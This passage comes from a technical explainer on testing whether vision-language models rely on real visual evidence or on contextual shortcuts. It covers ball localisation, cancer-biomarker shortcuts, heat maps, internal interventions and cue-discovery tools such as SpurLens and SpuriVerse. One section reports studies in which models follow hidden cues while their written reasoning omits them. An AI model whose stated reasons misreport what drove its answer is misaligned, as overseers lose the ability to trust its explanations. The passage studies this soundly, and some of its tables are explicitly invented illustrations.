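The last row, which is not in the paper, is included for comparison. A model that ignores both the picture and the user's statement scores 50 on PriorRobust, so the two oldest models did much worse than a constant answer, probably because they often agreed with the user. PerceptionAbility covers only objects that are present, so a model can score high by often answering "yes". Neither score measures the influence of the scene, because the experimenters never showed the same object in both a typical and an atypical setting.

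For the ball, an experimenter could ask the neutral question, then one version in which the user expects a ball and another in which the user expects none. The model should also be able to answer "not visible" or "visible but hard to make out", so that pressure to give a definite answer doesn't inflate the context effect. An effect that appears with only one wording is weak evidence of how the model uses pictures in general.

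### Moving the ball

A "yes" doesn't show where the model locates the ball. A more direct test of localisation is to move the ball to an unlikely place and check whether the model's answer changes to match. No published study appears to have done this with a ball and a vision-language model, so the design below is a proposal.

1. Choose photographs in which the ball is where the players' positions suggest. Remove it by inpainting and ask the model to guess where it was, which gives the place that the model infers from context.
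2. Paste the same ball somewhere unlikely but physically possible, such as the empty back corner of the court. Adjust its size for distance, and match the blur and lighting.
3. Make a control copy by pasting the ball back in its original place, so that both copies have been through the same editing.
4. Ask for the ball's location, and allow "not visible" as an answer.
5. Count how many answers are on the ball, at the place inferred from context, somewhere else, or "not visible".

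Invented results for 200 photographs might look like this:

| Answer | Ball back in its original place | Ball in an unlikely place |
|---|---|---|
| On the ball | 180 | 124 |
| At the place inferred from context | Same place as the ball | 46 |
| Somewhere else | 12 | 18 |
| Not visible | 8 | 12 |

The model finds the moved ball in 62% of pictures. The right baseline is the 90% it finds when the ball is put back in its original place, so moving the ball lowers accuracy by 28 percentage points. Most of that drop comes from the 46 answers that point to where the context suggests the ball should be. The average distance between answer and ball would hide this pattern, because a model that points exactly at the ball half the time and at the players the other half can have the same average error as one that always points halfway between the ball and the players.

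The model could still have given the 46 answers either because the signal from the ball was weak or because it used a good signal unreliably. Enlarging the ball would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model then follows the ball nearly every time, the original signal was probably too weak. If it still points to the players when the ball is large and clear, it isn't using the evidence properly.

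Position can also matter by itself. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) put the same picture at different positions in a composite image. The models identified the relevant region wherever it was, but their answers were biased towards some positions. To control for this, one can paste the ball in the same corner of a court without players. Mirroring the photograph would also show whether the model favours one side.

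The nearest precedent is *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), which pasted objects into photographs and moved them across the picture in small steps. As an elephant moved around a living room, an object detector sometimes missed it and once labeled it a chair. In some versions, the detector also missed a cup and a book that it had detected before. Even when a pasted object covered none of the original objects, it noticeably changed the detections of those objects at 4.5% of positions. These detectors are long out of date, but the result is a reason to check whether a pasted ball changes a model's output about the players.

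Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that pasting creates abrupt edges unlike those in real photographs. In the ball test, such edges could make the ball harder to recognise or more conspicuous. The ball is also easier to spot in an open corner of the court than in a crowd of players. A high score would therefore show that the ball's pixels can determine the answer when they stand out, but the model might still rely on the players when the ball is among them.

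### Tests without editing

When an experimenter can't edit the inputs convincingly, or already has enough natural exceptions, they can divide the examples into groups in which the suspected cue is constant and score the model on each group. For the ball, they would separately score the two kinds of photograph in the earlier hand-rule example.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a large study of this kind, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. The researchers tested models that predict biomarkers, such as mutations in the BRAF gene, from microscope images of tumours. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model could therefore seem to detect the mutation when it has only detected signs of MSI.

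An invented example shows how grouping exposes this. Suppose that 100 out of 200 tumours with MSI have the mutation, compared with 40 out of 800 without MSI, and that a model predicts a mutation whenever it detects MSI. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on tumours with and without the mutation:

| | Mutated tumours correct | Unmutated tumours correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
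| All tumours | 100 of 140 (71%) | 760 of 860 (88%) | 80% |
| With MSI | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Without MSI | 0 of 40 | 760 of 760 | 50% |

The model scores 80% overall but does no better than chance among tumours with MSI or among those without it. Plain accuracy would show this less clearly, because the model gets 95% of the tumours without MSI right just by never predicting a mutation in them.

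In the real study, accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), the study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, and performance also often fell when the researchers grouped them by the total number of mutations in the tumour. This is good evidence that the overall scores depended partly on related features. But scores within the groups would have to be close to chance to show that the models learned nothing about the biomarkers themselves.

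The score can also fall for other reasons. High-grade tumours may look more alike than tumours in general, which would make any prediction harder. Small groups give unreliable scores, and other cues can still vary within a group that holds one constant. The method also requires a record of the cue for every example. And a cue such as tumour grade may partly result from the mutation, in which case holding it constant removes some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

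The Warwick researchers also compared the models with a baseline that used only tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone scored about 75%. A hospital that has the grade would gain little from such a model. But the comparison doesn't prove that the models use grade, because a model that relied entirely on other evidence could score the same.

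A permutation test that shuffles the right answers among patients with the same grade can address part of this gap. The shuffling preserves the link between grade and biomarker but breaks any other link between the images and the biomarker. If the model scores as well on the shuffled answers as on the real ones, there is no sign that it has learned anything about the biomarker beyond what can be predicted from the grade. If its score drops, it has learned something more, though that could be another shortcut.

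For the ball, a context-only baseline could be a small model that receives the players' positions and poses but no picture. Simpler baselines, such as always pointing to the middle of the picture, are also worth including. If a vision-language model given the full photograph barely beats such a baseline, the test set can't show that the model uses the ball. Adding photographs in which the baseline fails would make the test more informative, and the four-version and moved-ball tests could then show what the model relies on.

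## What can heat maps, internal measurements and the model's own explanations show?

Editing a photograph can show that a model's answer depends on the players, but not how the model gets from the picture to the answer. Heat maps and measurements inside the model provide some evidence about that process, and many models will also write out their reasons. Any of these can suggest which cue a model used, but these suggestions have often failed when researchers tested them by changing the input.

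### Making a heat map

A gradient-based attribution map starts from the score the model gives its answer, such as "left". The gradient for a pixel is how fast that score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A program can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network and colour each pixel by its gradient.

A high gradient doesn't always mean a large contribution. In the two-feature classifier described earlier, the raised hand and the ball each contributed about 1.4 to the score after 1,000 training steps. But the hand's values were ten times as large as the ball's, so its weight was a tenth as large. On a plain gradient map, the ball would look ten times as important as the hand, although removing either would lower the score equally. Multiplying each gradient by its input's value fixes this. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients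 as the picture changes gradually from blank to complete. This helps when the model is already so certain that small changes to the picture have no effect.

Attention-based maps use the weights with which tokens draw on one another. Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, give the usual measure for one head and one picture:

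attention to a region = (1/|Q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over a chosen set Q of text tokens, j runs over the image tokens in the region, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. Calculating this for each image token separately gives a heat map, often after averaging over heads and layers.

The choice of Q strongly affects which heads rank highest. Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to the relevant region. When they changed only Q, for example from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, a median of 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same. By comparison, rankings from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads in common.

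They then stopped the selected heads from attending to the picture. For two sets chosen using the words of a request such as "Find the truck", this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, after subtracting the effect on an unrelated picture. Blocking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Blocking any of the sets chosen using the last token lowered the probability no more than blocking random heads did, so a head can attend to the right region without being needed for the answer.

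### Would a map reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

Heat maps and similar explanations have a reputation for exposing shortcuts, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they would help someone who did not know what to look for. They planted the cues themselves, so they knew the right answer:

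1. They added a cue to the training pictures of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty, in a task that sorts X-rays by bone age. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the other tasks were grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.
2. They added the cue to pictures that a trained model had put in other classes. If more than 85% switched to the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They also trained normal models, for which less than 10% switched.
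3. They compared the two models' maps using a score of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The table compares heat maps for pictures that contain the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. If the heat maps are informative, the similarity should be high for the model that relies on the tag and low for the normal model.

| Method | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: normal | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
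|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but almost as much when it didn't. With the dogs, the plain gradient map of the normal model was slightly closer to the ideal map. Some of the similarity may come from areas blank in both maps. Even so, a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. All the methods also did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

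For unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on pictures without the tag. They reasoned that if the maps look alike, the user will have no warning. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods, so most of the maps differed. This comparison needs a baseline, since two normal models trained separately might differ just as much. In practice, most users have only one model, and a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight the tag.

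The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a SmoothGrad map, even among people who knew about the possible cues. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a user-defined concept. The maps had some effect, because people who didn't know about the cues gave the normal classifier a median of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so most of them did not reject the faulty model.

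*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more hopeful case that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on that ability. A good score would make a method worth trying, but it would not show that a particular map had found a shortcut.

Sports pictures pose a further problem because the cue and the target can be next to each other. After LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a broadcast frame, a 7-pixel ball and the fingertips touching it can share a patch. A heat map with one value per patch can't show which of them affected the model's answer.

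### Do the maps match what the model uses?

Researchers can test a map by covering the region it highlights and, as a control, a random region of the same size. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports this test for Qwen3-VL-4B, on questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers divided each picture into 64 cells and covered the 8 that each map rated highest:

| Map | Answers changed, questions about text in pictures | Answers changed, questions about scenes |
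|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The attention map did no better than randomly chosen cells on questions about scenes. The occlusion map comes from covering one cell at a time and measuring the effect, so it has an advantage in a test that also covers cells.

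AnswerMap, the paper's own method, cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains the object. It then multiplies each row's probability of "yes" by each column's. The paper argues that this guarantees reliance on the image. That is true, but the model can still rely on the players instead of the ball. It might give a high probability of "yes" for a strip that shows a raised arm but no ball, and the map would then show where the model predicts a ball based on the arm.

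A heat map can be faithful even when the model is poorly grounded. If a map highlights the raised arm, and covering the arm changes the answer, the map has correctly identified a cue the model uses, but the model's grounding is poor. A map can also wrongly suggest that a model ignored the context, as in the earlier tennis-racket example.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested both properties on chest X-rays. They covered one small patch at a time to find which patches affected the answer, then compared the result with the attention map. The correlation was −0.10 for Google's MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. MedGemma had a correlation of +0.06 on a second collection. These correlations are so close to zero that the maps revealed almost nothing about which patches mattered. But covering a single patch is a noisy test, because neighbouring patches may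 contain the same information. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the X-ray.

The evidence on whether the maps fell in the right place is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper stresses that no vision-language model's map had more than 22% of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines, and it presents two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls that pass. But one of those classifiers had only 20.9% of its map's weight inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language model.

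A sharply focused heat map doesn't indicate that the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small models and found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the models needed at least some of those patches. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that attend to the right evidence in their later layers but still answer wrongly.

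Attention can be informative when a model has a component built to select regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested such a component on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. Masking the regions it attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention maps therefore vary in quality, and each kind needs its own masking test.

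### Intervening inside the model

Researchers can also change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its answer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did this to find out how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 locate objects.

They worried that a model might name or locate an object from its surroundings alone, so they first built a control set. They took 6,403 labelled objects in COCO photographs and removed each one with the inpainting program LaMa. They kept a pair of pictures only if each of the three models identified the object in the original and did not identify it after removal, which left 2,248 objects.

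The researchers then replaced the image tokens that overlapped the object with an average token calculated from many other images. As controls, they replaced similar numbers of tokens chosen either at random or for having the highest integrated gradients. The location score is the average success rate at the three IoU thresholds given earlier, and the naming score is how often the model included the object when listing the contents of an image.

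| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B: location | LLaVA-7B: naming | LLaVA-13B: location | LLaVA-13B: naming | InternVL-3.5: location | InternVL-3.5: naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 47.0% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object | 5.9% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 31.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Object and one ring of tokens around it | 0.7% | 11.3% | 0.6% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 23.7% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 15.8% | 44.0% | 13.1% | 49.2% | 16.2% | 71.0% |
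| Random | 35.1% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 63.9% | 70.5% | 83.0% |

Locating these objects depended heavily on their own tokens. The integrated-gradients row also tests that attribution method, which found many of the tokens that mattered for location but missed most of what InternVL needed to name the object.

The models still named 19% to 33% of the objects after the researchers replaced the objects' tokens. The models may have relied on context. But the researchers replaced the tokens after the encoder had processed the picture, so the encoder may already have spread information about the objects into neighbouring tokens. Inpainting avoids this problem because it removes the object before the encoder receives the picture.

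In another test, the researchers copied an object's tokens into the area around it, and the predicted boxes grew to match. They conclude that the models use an object's tokens to mark its extent, largely regardless of how those tokens are arranged. This fits LLaVA-7B, whose location score stayed at 35.3% when they shuffled the tokens within the object. But InternVL's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so that model did depend on the arrangement.

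To find where the language model uses the object's tokens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to them in four layers at a time. This hurt performance most in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle and later layers of InternVL.

They narrowed the search to single heads with activation patching. They ran the model on a picture with the object and on the copy without it, then transferred one head's activity from the first run into the second. The measure is

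mediation fraction = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with)

where P is the model's perplexity on the right answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more likely. If P is 9 without the object, 3 with it and 6 after patching, the head has restored half of the difference.

In tests on 50 pictures, most heads had a fraction near zero. The few influential ones were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. The top ten heads for naming and the top ten for locating had only one or two in common. Yet disabling the naming heads also made the models much worse at locating objects, which suggests that they identify an object before they locate it.

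That last test used comparison heads with fractions near zero, many of which are in different layers from the tested heads. Disabling any heads in the tested heads' layers might do more damage than disabling heads elsewhere. Kadir and Sonntag used a better control, many random sets of heads from the same layers. In their steering test, which redirected heads to a chosen region, scores for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so one random set isn't enough for a comparison.

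### What the control set left out

The token experiment explains how localisation works when context alone isn't enough. It can't show how often context is enough, because the researchers had already excluded cases in which a model still identified a removed object.

The filter removed 4,155 of the 6,403 objects, or 65%. These included objects that a model had missed in the original picture, and one model's failure was enough to exclude an object for all three, so 65% isn't the share that models could identify from context. The paper doesn't count these cases separately. According to its appendix, when the models listed the objects in a picture, they included an object that had been edited out 27% to 45% of the time. When asked a yes-or-no question, they said it was present 56% to 70% of the time. Context or traces of the editing therefore often led the models to report an object that wasn't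 there.

It is also unclear which question the filter used. It can't have been the list question that produced the naming scores, because then the models would have named 100% of the objects in the untouched pictures, and they named 58% to 83%.

The researchers also excluded objects that covered less than 0.4% of the picture. A ball 40 pixels across covers less than 0.1% of a full broadcast frame, so it would have been excluded. An experimenter could study the ball by replacing the players' tokens and keeping the ball's, then doing the reverse, in all the photographs. The results would be easiest to interpret alongside inpainted versions of the same photographs, since token replacement can leave information about the players in other tokens.

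### Does the model name the cue that swayed it?

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether this reasoning mentions the cues that change the answer. They took 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera and made two versions of each, one where a cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside an option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, they used another model to check whether the reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

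Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason named the cues more often than other models, which almost never did. But they named visual cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or whether an object was on the left or right. Some models reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue favoured. This switch is a useful warning sign, but it was less common with visual cues.

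The researchers also used two collections with natural cues. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and in CelebA, a person's gender is correlated with having blond hair. The table gives results for four of the 12 models:

| | Birds: accuracy, cue helps / misleads | Says it relied on background | Hair: accuracy, cue helps / misleads | Says it relied on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
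| Llama 3.2 11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% / 75% | 88% | 92% / 82% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

Across all 12 models, explanations mentioned the background 41% to 94% of the time and gender at most 1% of the time. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use. This is plausible, but the models also relied less on gender. The gap in accuracy never exceeded 10 percentage points in the hair task, where gender was the cue, but reached 64 in the bird task, where background was the cue. The datasets don't have two versions of each picture, so they can't show which answers the cue changed. Many of the explanations that left out gender may have been accurate.

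In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations mention the objects that affect their answers. For each of about 5,300 questions and statements about some 3,400 pictures, they removed one object from the picture and compared eight open models' answers before and after. When the removal changed a model's preferred answer, its step-by-step reasoning mentioned the object 34% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Explanations written after the answer mentioned it slightly more often, 45% to 59% of the time.

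These rates probably understate how faithful the reasoning was. As a control, the researchers put 500 pictures through the same editor without removing anything. For Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning, 8.0% of answers changed, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed an object. More than half of the changes may therefore have happened without the removal, and a faithful explanation would not need to mention the object in those cases. Still, this model mentioned the object in 37% of all cases in that collection and in only 47% of those where its answer changed, so a mention is weak evidence of whether the object mattered.

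### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

Suppose a model places the ball at a volleyball player's raised hand and writes, "I can see the ball at her fingertips." It might write this whether it detected the ball or inferred its position from her arm. If it writes this in 95% of cases where it used the ball and 85% of cases where it used the arm, the sentence is about 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.1 times as likely when the model used the ball as when it used the arm. Starting from even odds, the sentence raises the probability that the model used the ball from 50% to only about 53%.

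In the remaining cases, the model writes that it went by the arm. This happens 15% of the time when it did use the arm and 5% of the time when it didn't, so such an explanation raises the probability that it used the arm from 50% to 75%. That is better evidence than a claim to have seen the ball, but it is rare. Prompting for more reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since the models in Spot the Ball wrote more about gaze when prompted but did not reliably guess better.

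Even a model that mentions a misleading cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of shapes and added marks to the pictures that suggested a wrong answer. On 50 pictures that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the suggested answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose that answer 49 times and mentioned neither cue in only 6 of those cases. By the usual measure its explanations had become more open, but it made more errors. Most of those explanations mentioned only the written hint, and only eight mentioned the marks.

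Small runs on newer models had mixed results. With both cues present, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never followed them on 48 questions about recoloured photographs. On harder comparisons of artistic style and visual similarity, it followed them in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 of these comparisons but mentioned them in 15. These cues openly suggest an answer, so the rates may not apply to a cue that is part of the scene, like a raised arm.

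Researchers sometimes test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by giving it better reasoning and checking whether the answer improves. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. Replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written without the cues raised its accuracy from 6% to 60%. However, the model may have just copied the answer contained in that reasoning, because giving it only the answer raised accuracy to 76%, while giving it the reasoning with the answer removed resulted in only 2% accuracy.

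A written reason is more useful when it makes a testable prediction. If the model's stated reason is a white ball above the net, an experimenter can erase the ball and ask again. If the new answer still describes a white ball there, the stated reason was wrong.

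## How can cues that nobody suspected be found?

An experimenter can test a cue by editing it out of a photograph, but only after suspecting that the model relies on it. Researchers have looked for unsuspected cues in two main ways. One is to have a language model propose dozens of cues and test them all. The other is to collect a model's errors and work back to their causes.

### Proposing cues and testing them all

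*SpurLens*, by Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, automates the first approach:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of a target, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Further prompts remove anything that is part of the target, nearly always accompanies it or would be hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. The object detector OWLv2 searches every picture for the remaining cues. A picture's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence in any box with that label, or zero if there is no such box.
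3. For each cue, the program ranks the pictures by score and takes the top and bottom 50 or 100.
4. The model under test answers three versions of a yes-or-no question about whether the target is in each picture.
5. The program subtracts the "yes" rate in the bottom group from the rate in the top group, and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

It does this separately for pictures with and without the target, which gives two measures:

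recognition gap = P(yes | target and cue) − P(yes | target, no cue)

hallucination gap = P(yes | cue, no target) − P(yes | neither)

These are the two context effects from the four-version volleyball test, except that SpurLens estimates them from different, unedited photographs.

Hosseini and colleagues tested five models on Hard ImageNet, 100 other ImageNet classes and 79 COCO classes. The table gives the COCO results:

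| | "Yes" with target: cue / no cue | "Yes" without target: cue / no cue | Recognition gap | Largest gap from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% / 80.1% | 13.5% / 1.8% | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% | 10.5 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% / 79.6% | 21.8% / 2.7% | 16.0 | 8.4 |
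| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% | 20.4 | 10.6 |

The last column matters because step 5 picks the largest of many gaps, and some gaps are large by luck. Suppose a model recognises 78% of targets whatever else is in the picture. The difference between its scores on two random groups of 100 pictures has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the largest of 16 such differences averages about 10 points. When Hosseini and colleagues ran this check with random rankings, they found gaps more than half as large as the ones they report for COCO.

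The COCO averages are well above the random baseline, so SpurLens finds real differences there. On Hard ImageNet, however, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the random baseline. Choosing the cue on half of the pictures and measuring its gap on the other half would remove the bias that comes from using the same pictures for both.

Chance explains less of the gaps in hallucination rates. If a model reports absent objects 3% of the time regardless of the scene, the largest of 16 gaps would average only about 4 percentage points by chance.

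### What it found in sports pictures

For COCO's "sports ball" class, the strongest cues were turf, jerseys and referees. The recognition gaps were 9 to 15 points, not much larger than chance would produce for an average class. These gaps are weak evidence that the models needed any of these cues to recognise a ball.

The researchers left balls out of the main hallucination test because many balls in COCO have no label, so a "yes" scored as false might be correct. In another experiment, they included balls and dropped the image patches that covered the labelled object before the encoder processed them. Llama then reported a ball 38 points more often in pictures with jerseys than in pictures without. The gap was 21 points for LLaVA, with referees as the cue, and 11 points for Qwen2-VL, with jerseys as the cue.

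This fits the idea that players make a model report a ball that isn't there. However, the missing labels are a problem here too, because a second, unlabelled ball might remain in the picture. This is more likely at a match than in a living room.

A court was the strongest cue for recognizing tennis rackets in all five models, with gaps of 12 to 19 points. A dog was the strongest cue for false reports of frisbees in three of the five. Plumb and colleagues had found the same link between dogs and frisbees in a much older classifier by editing pictures, so two different methods support it.

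### What the ranking can't separate

The largest recognition gap for any COCO object was for computer keyboards, which GPT-4o mini recognised 67 percentage points more often in the pictures that ranked highest for a wrist rest. Few people would have suspected wrist rests as a cue, but they may explain little of the gap. A detector is most likely to find a wrist rest in a close-up of a desk, where the keyboard is also large and clear. Pictures that rank high for one cue can therefore also differ in the target's size, visibility and surroundings. Erasing the wrist rests from the top-ranked pictures and retesting the model would show how much they mattered.

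Errors by the detector, OWLv2, seem to be a smaller problem. People agreed with it about 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet, at least for the pictures at the top and bottom of the rankings. For 20 object-cue pairs, the gaps calculated from human labels of the cues had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps.

The proposals are a more serious limit. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B propose cues. Between 42% and 52% of these nearly matched one of GPT-4's, and 62% to 69% were at least closely related. They infer that the choice of language model matters little, but models trained on similar text may also overlook the same cues. The prompt also asks for physical objects with short names, so it could produce "referee" but not the position of a player's arm or the fact that the ball is usually near the middle of the frame.

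### Do warnings help, and is the encoder to blame?

Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies on three of the models to reduce the effect of the cues that SpurLens found. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt left recognition gaps of 7 to 10 points, about the same as before. Telling LLaVA to watch for misleading backgrounds raised its false reports in pictures with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a description of the picture first reduced Qwen2-VL's false reports from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also reduced its recognition of real objects without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%, so the prompt had mostly made the model more likely to answer "no".

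The researchers also tested whether the bias was already in Qwen2-VL's vision encoder. They averaged the encoder's output over all the patches in each picture and trained simple classifiers to recognise the Hard ImageNet objects from the average. In one version of the test, these classifiers had a recognition gap of about 8 points, similar to the full model's.

The paper concludes that the encoder is largely responsible, but this test can't establish that. The new classifiers were trained on photographs in which object and cue usually appeared together, so they could have learned the shortcut themselves. Averaging the patches also dilutes the signal from a small object such as a puck. Finally, large gaps often appeared in different classes in the two tests (correlation 0.25 across 15 classes).

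### Working back from errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), started with a model's mistakes:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then examined each error and suggested which spurious cues might have caused it. This produced 1,717 candidates, of which human annotators kept 194.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. If the question was about the weather, for example, it might be sunny in both scenes, with someone holding an umbrella in only one. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures of each scene.
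4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without the cue.

This left 124 correlations. Each has its original question and ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. In one, a model says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In another, a figure jumping in the middle of the picture leads a model to give the wrong answer about someone sitting in the corner. Distractors more conspicuous than the target, like the jumping figure, make up 37% of the set, and objects that usually appear together make up 33%. A few of the rest involve the target's own appearance rather than its context, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

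The table gives results for five of the 15 models:

| | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 35.0% on the original questions. In a June 2025 preprint, Yang, Lee and colleagues reported best scores of 37.1% for a closed model and 37.9% for an open one. All these models are old by late 2026.

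### Why the scores are below chance

GPT-4o had already answered every original question wrongly, so it would have scored 0% if it had repeated its answers. Selecting questions this way also lowers other models' scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Suppose a test has 800 easy questions, which every model answers correctly 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which every model answers correctly 20% of the time. Every model then scores 80% overall. GPT-4o would miss about 40 easy questions and 160 hard ones. Of the 200 questions that GPT-4o missed, a second model would get about 38 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones right, which is 35%. The hard questions could be hard for any reason, including tiny objects or mistakes in the answer key, so a fall from about 80% to 35% is not by itself evidence of spurious cues.

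The synthetic pictures are better evidence because they show the same kind of scene with and without the cue. But the paper doesn't report the 15 models' results on the pictures without the cue, so we can't calculate how much the cues affected each model.

Step 4 also lets some harmless cues through. With ten pictures in each group, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures. A model that is right 70% of the time in both groups will show a difference that large in the expected direction about 11% of the time. With three models, a harmless cue could pass up to about 30% of the time. At that rate, about 30 of the 124 correlations could be due to chance.

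*MM-SpuBench* also started from errors, but used CLIP's. It uses pictures for which the right label ranked a little below CLIP's top few guesses. GPT-4 listed features of the right and wrong labels, and GPT-4V turned these into questions. GPT-4o scored 78.0% on the result, compared with 17.3% on the original SpuriVerse questions. The two sets differ in many ways, but we would expect such a gap if a model does worst on questions selected from its own errors. MM-SpuBench also has no matching pictures without the cue, so a wrong answer may have a cause other than the cue.

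### Training on misleading pictures

Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to resist cues they were not trained on. For each of five splits of the 124 correlations, they fine-tuned two models on most of the correlations and tested them on the remaining 25 or so.

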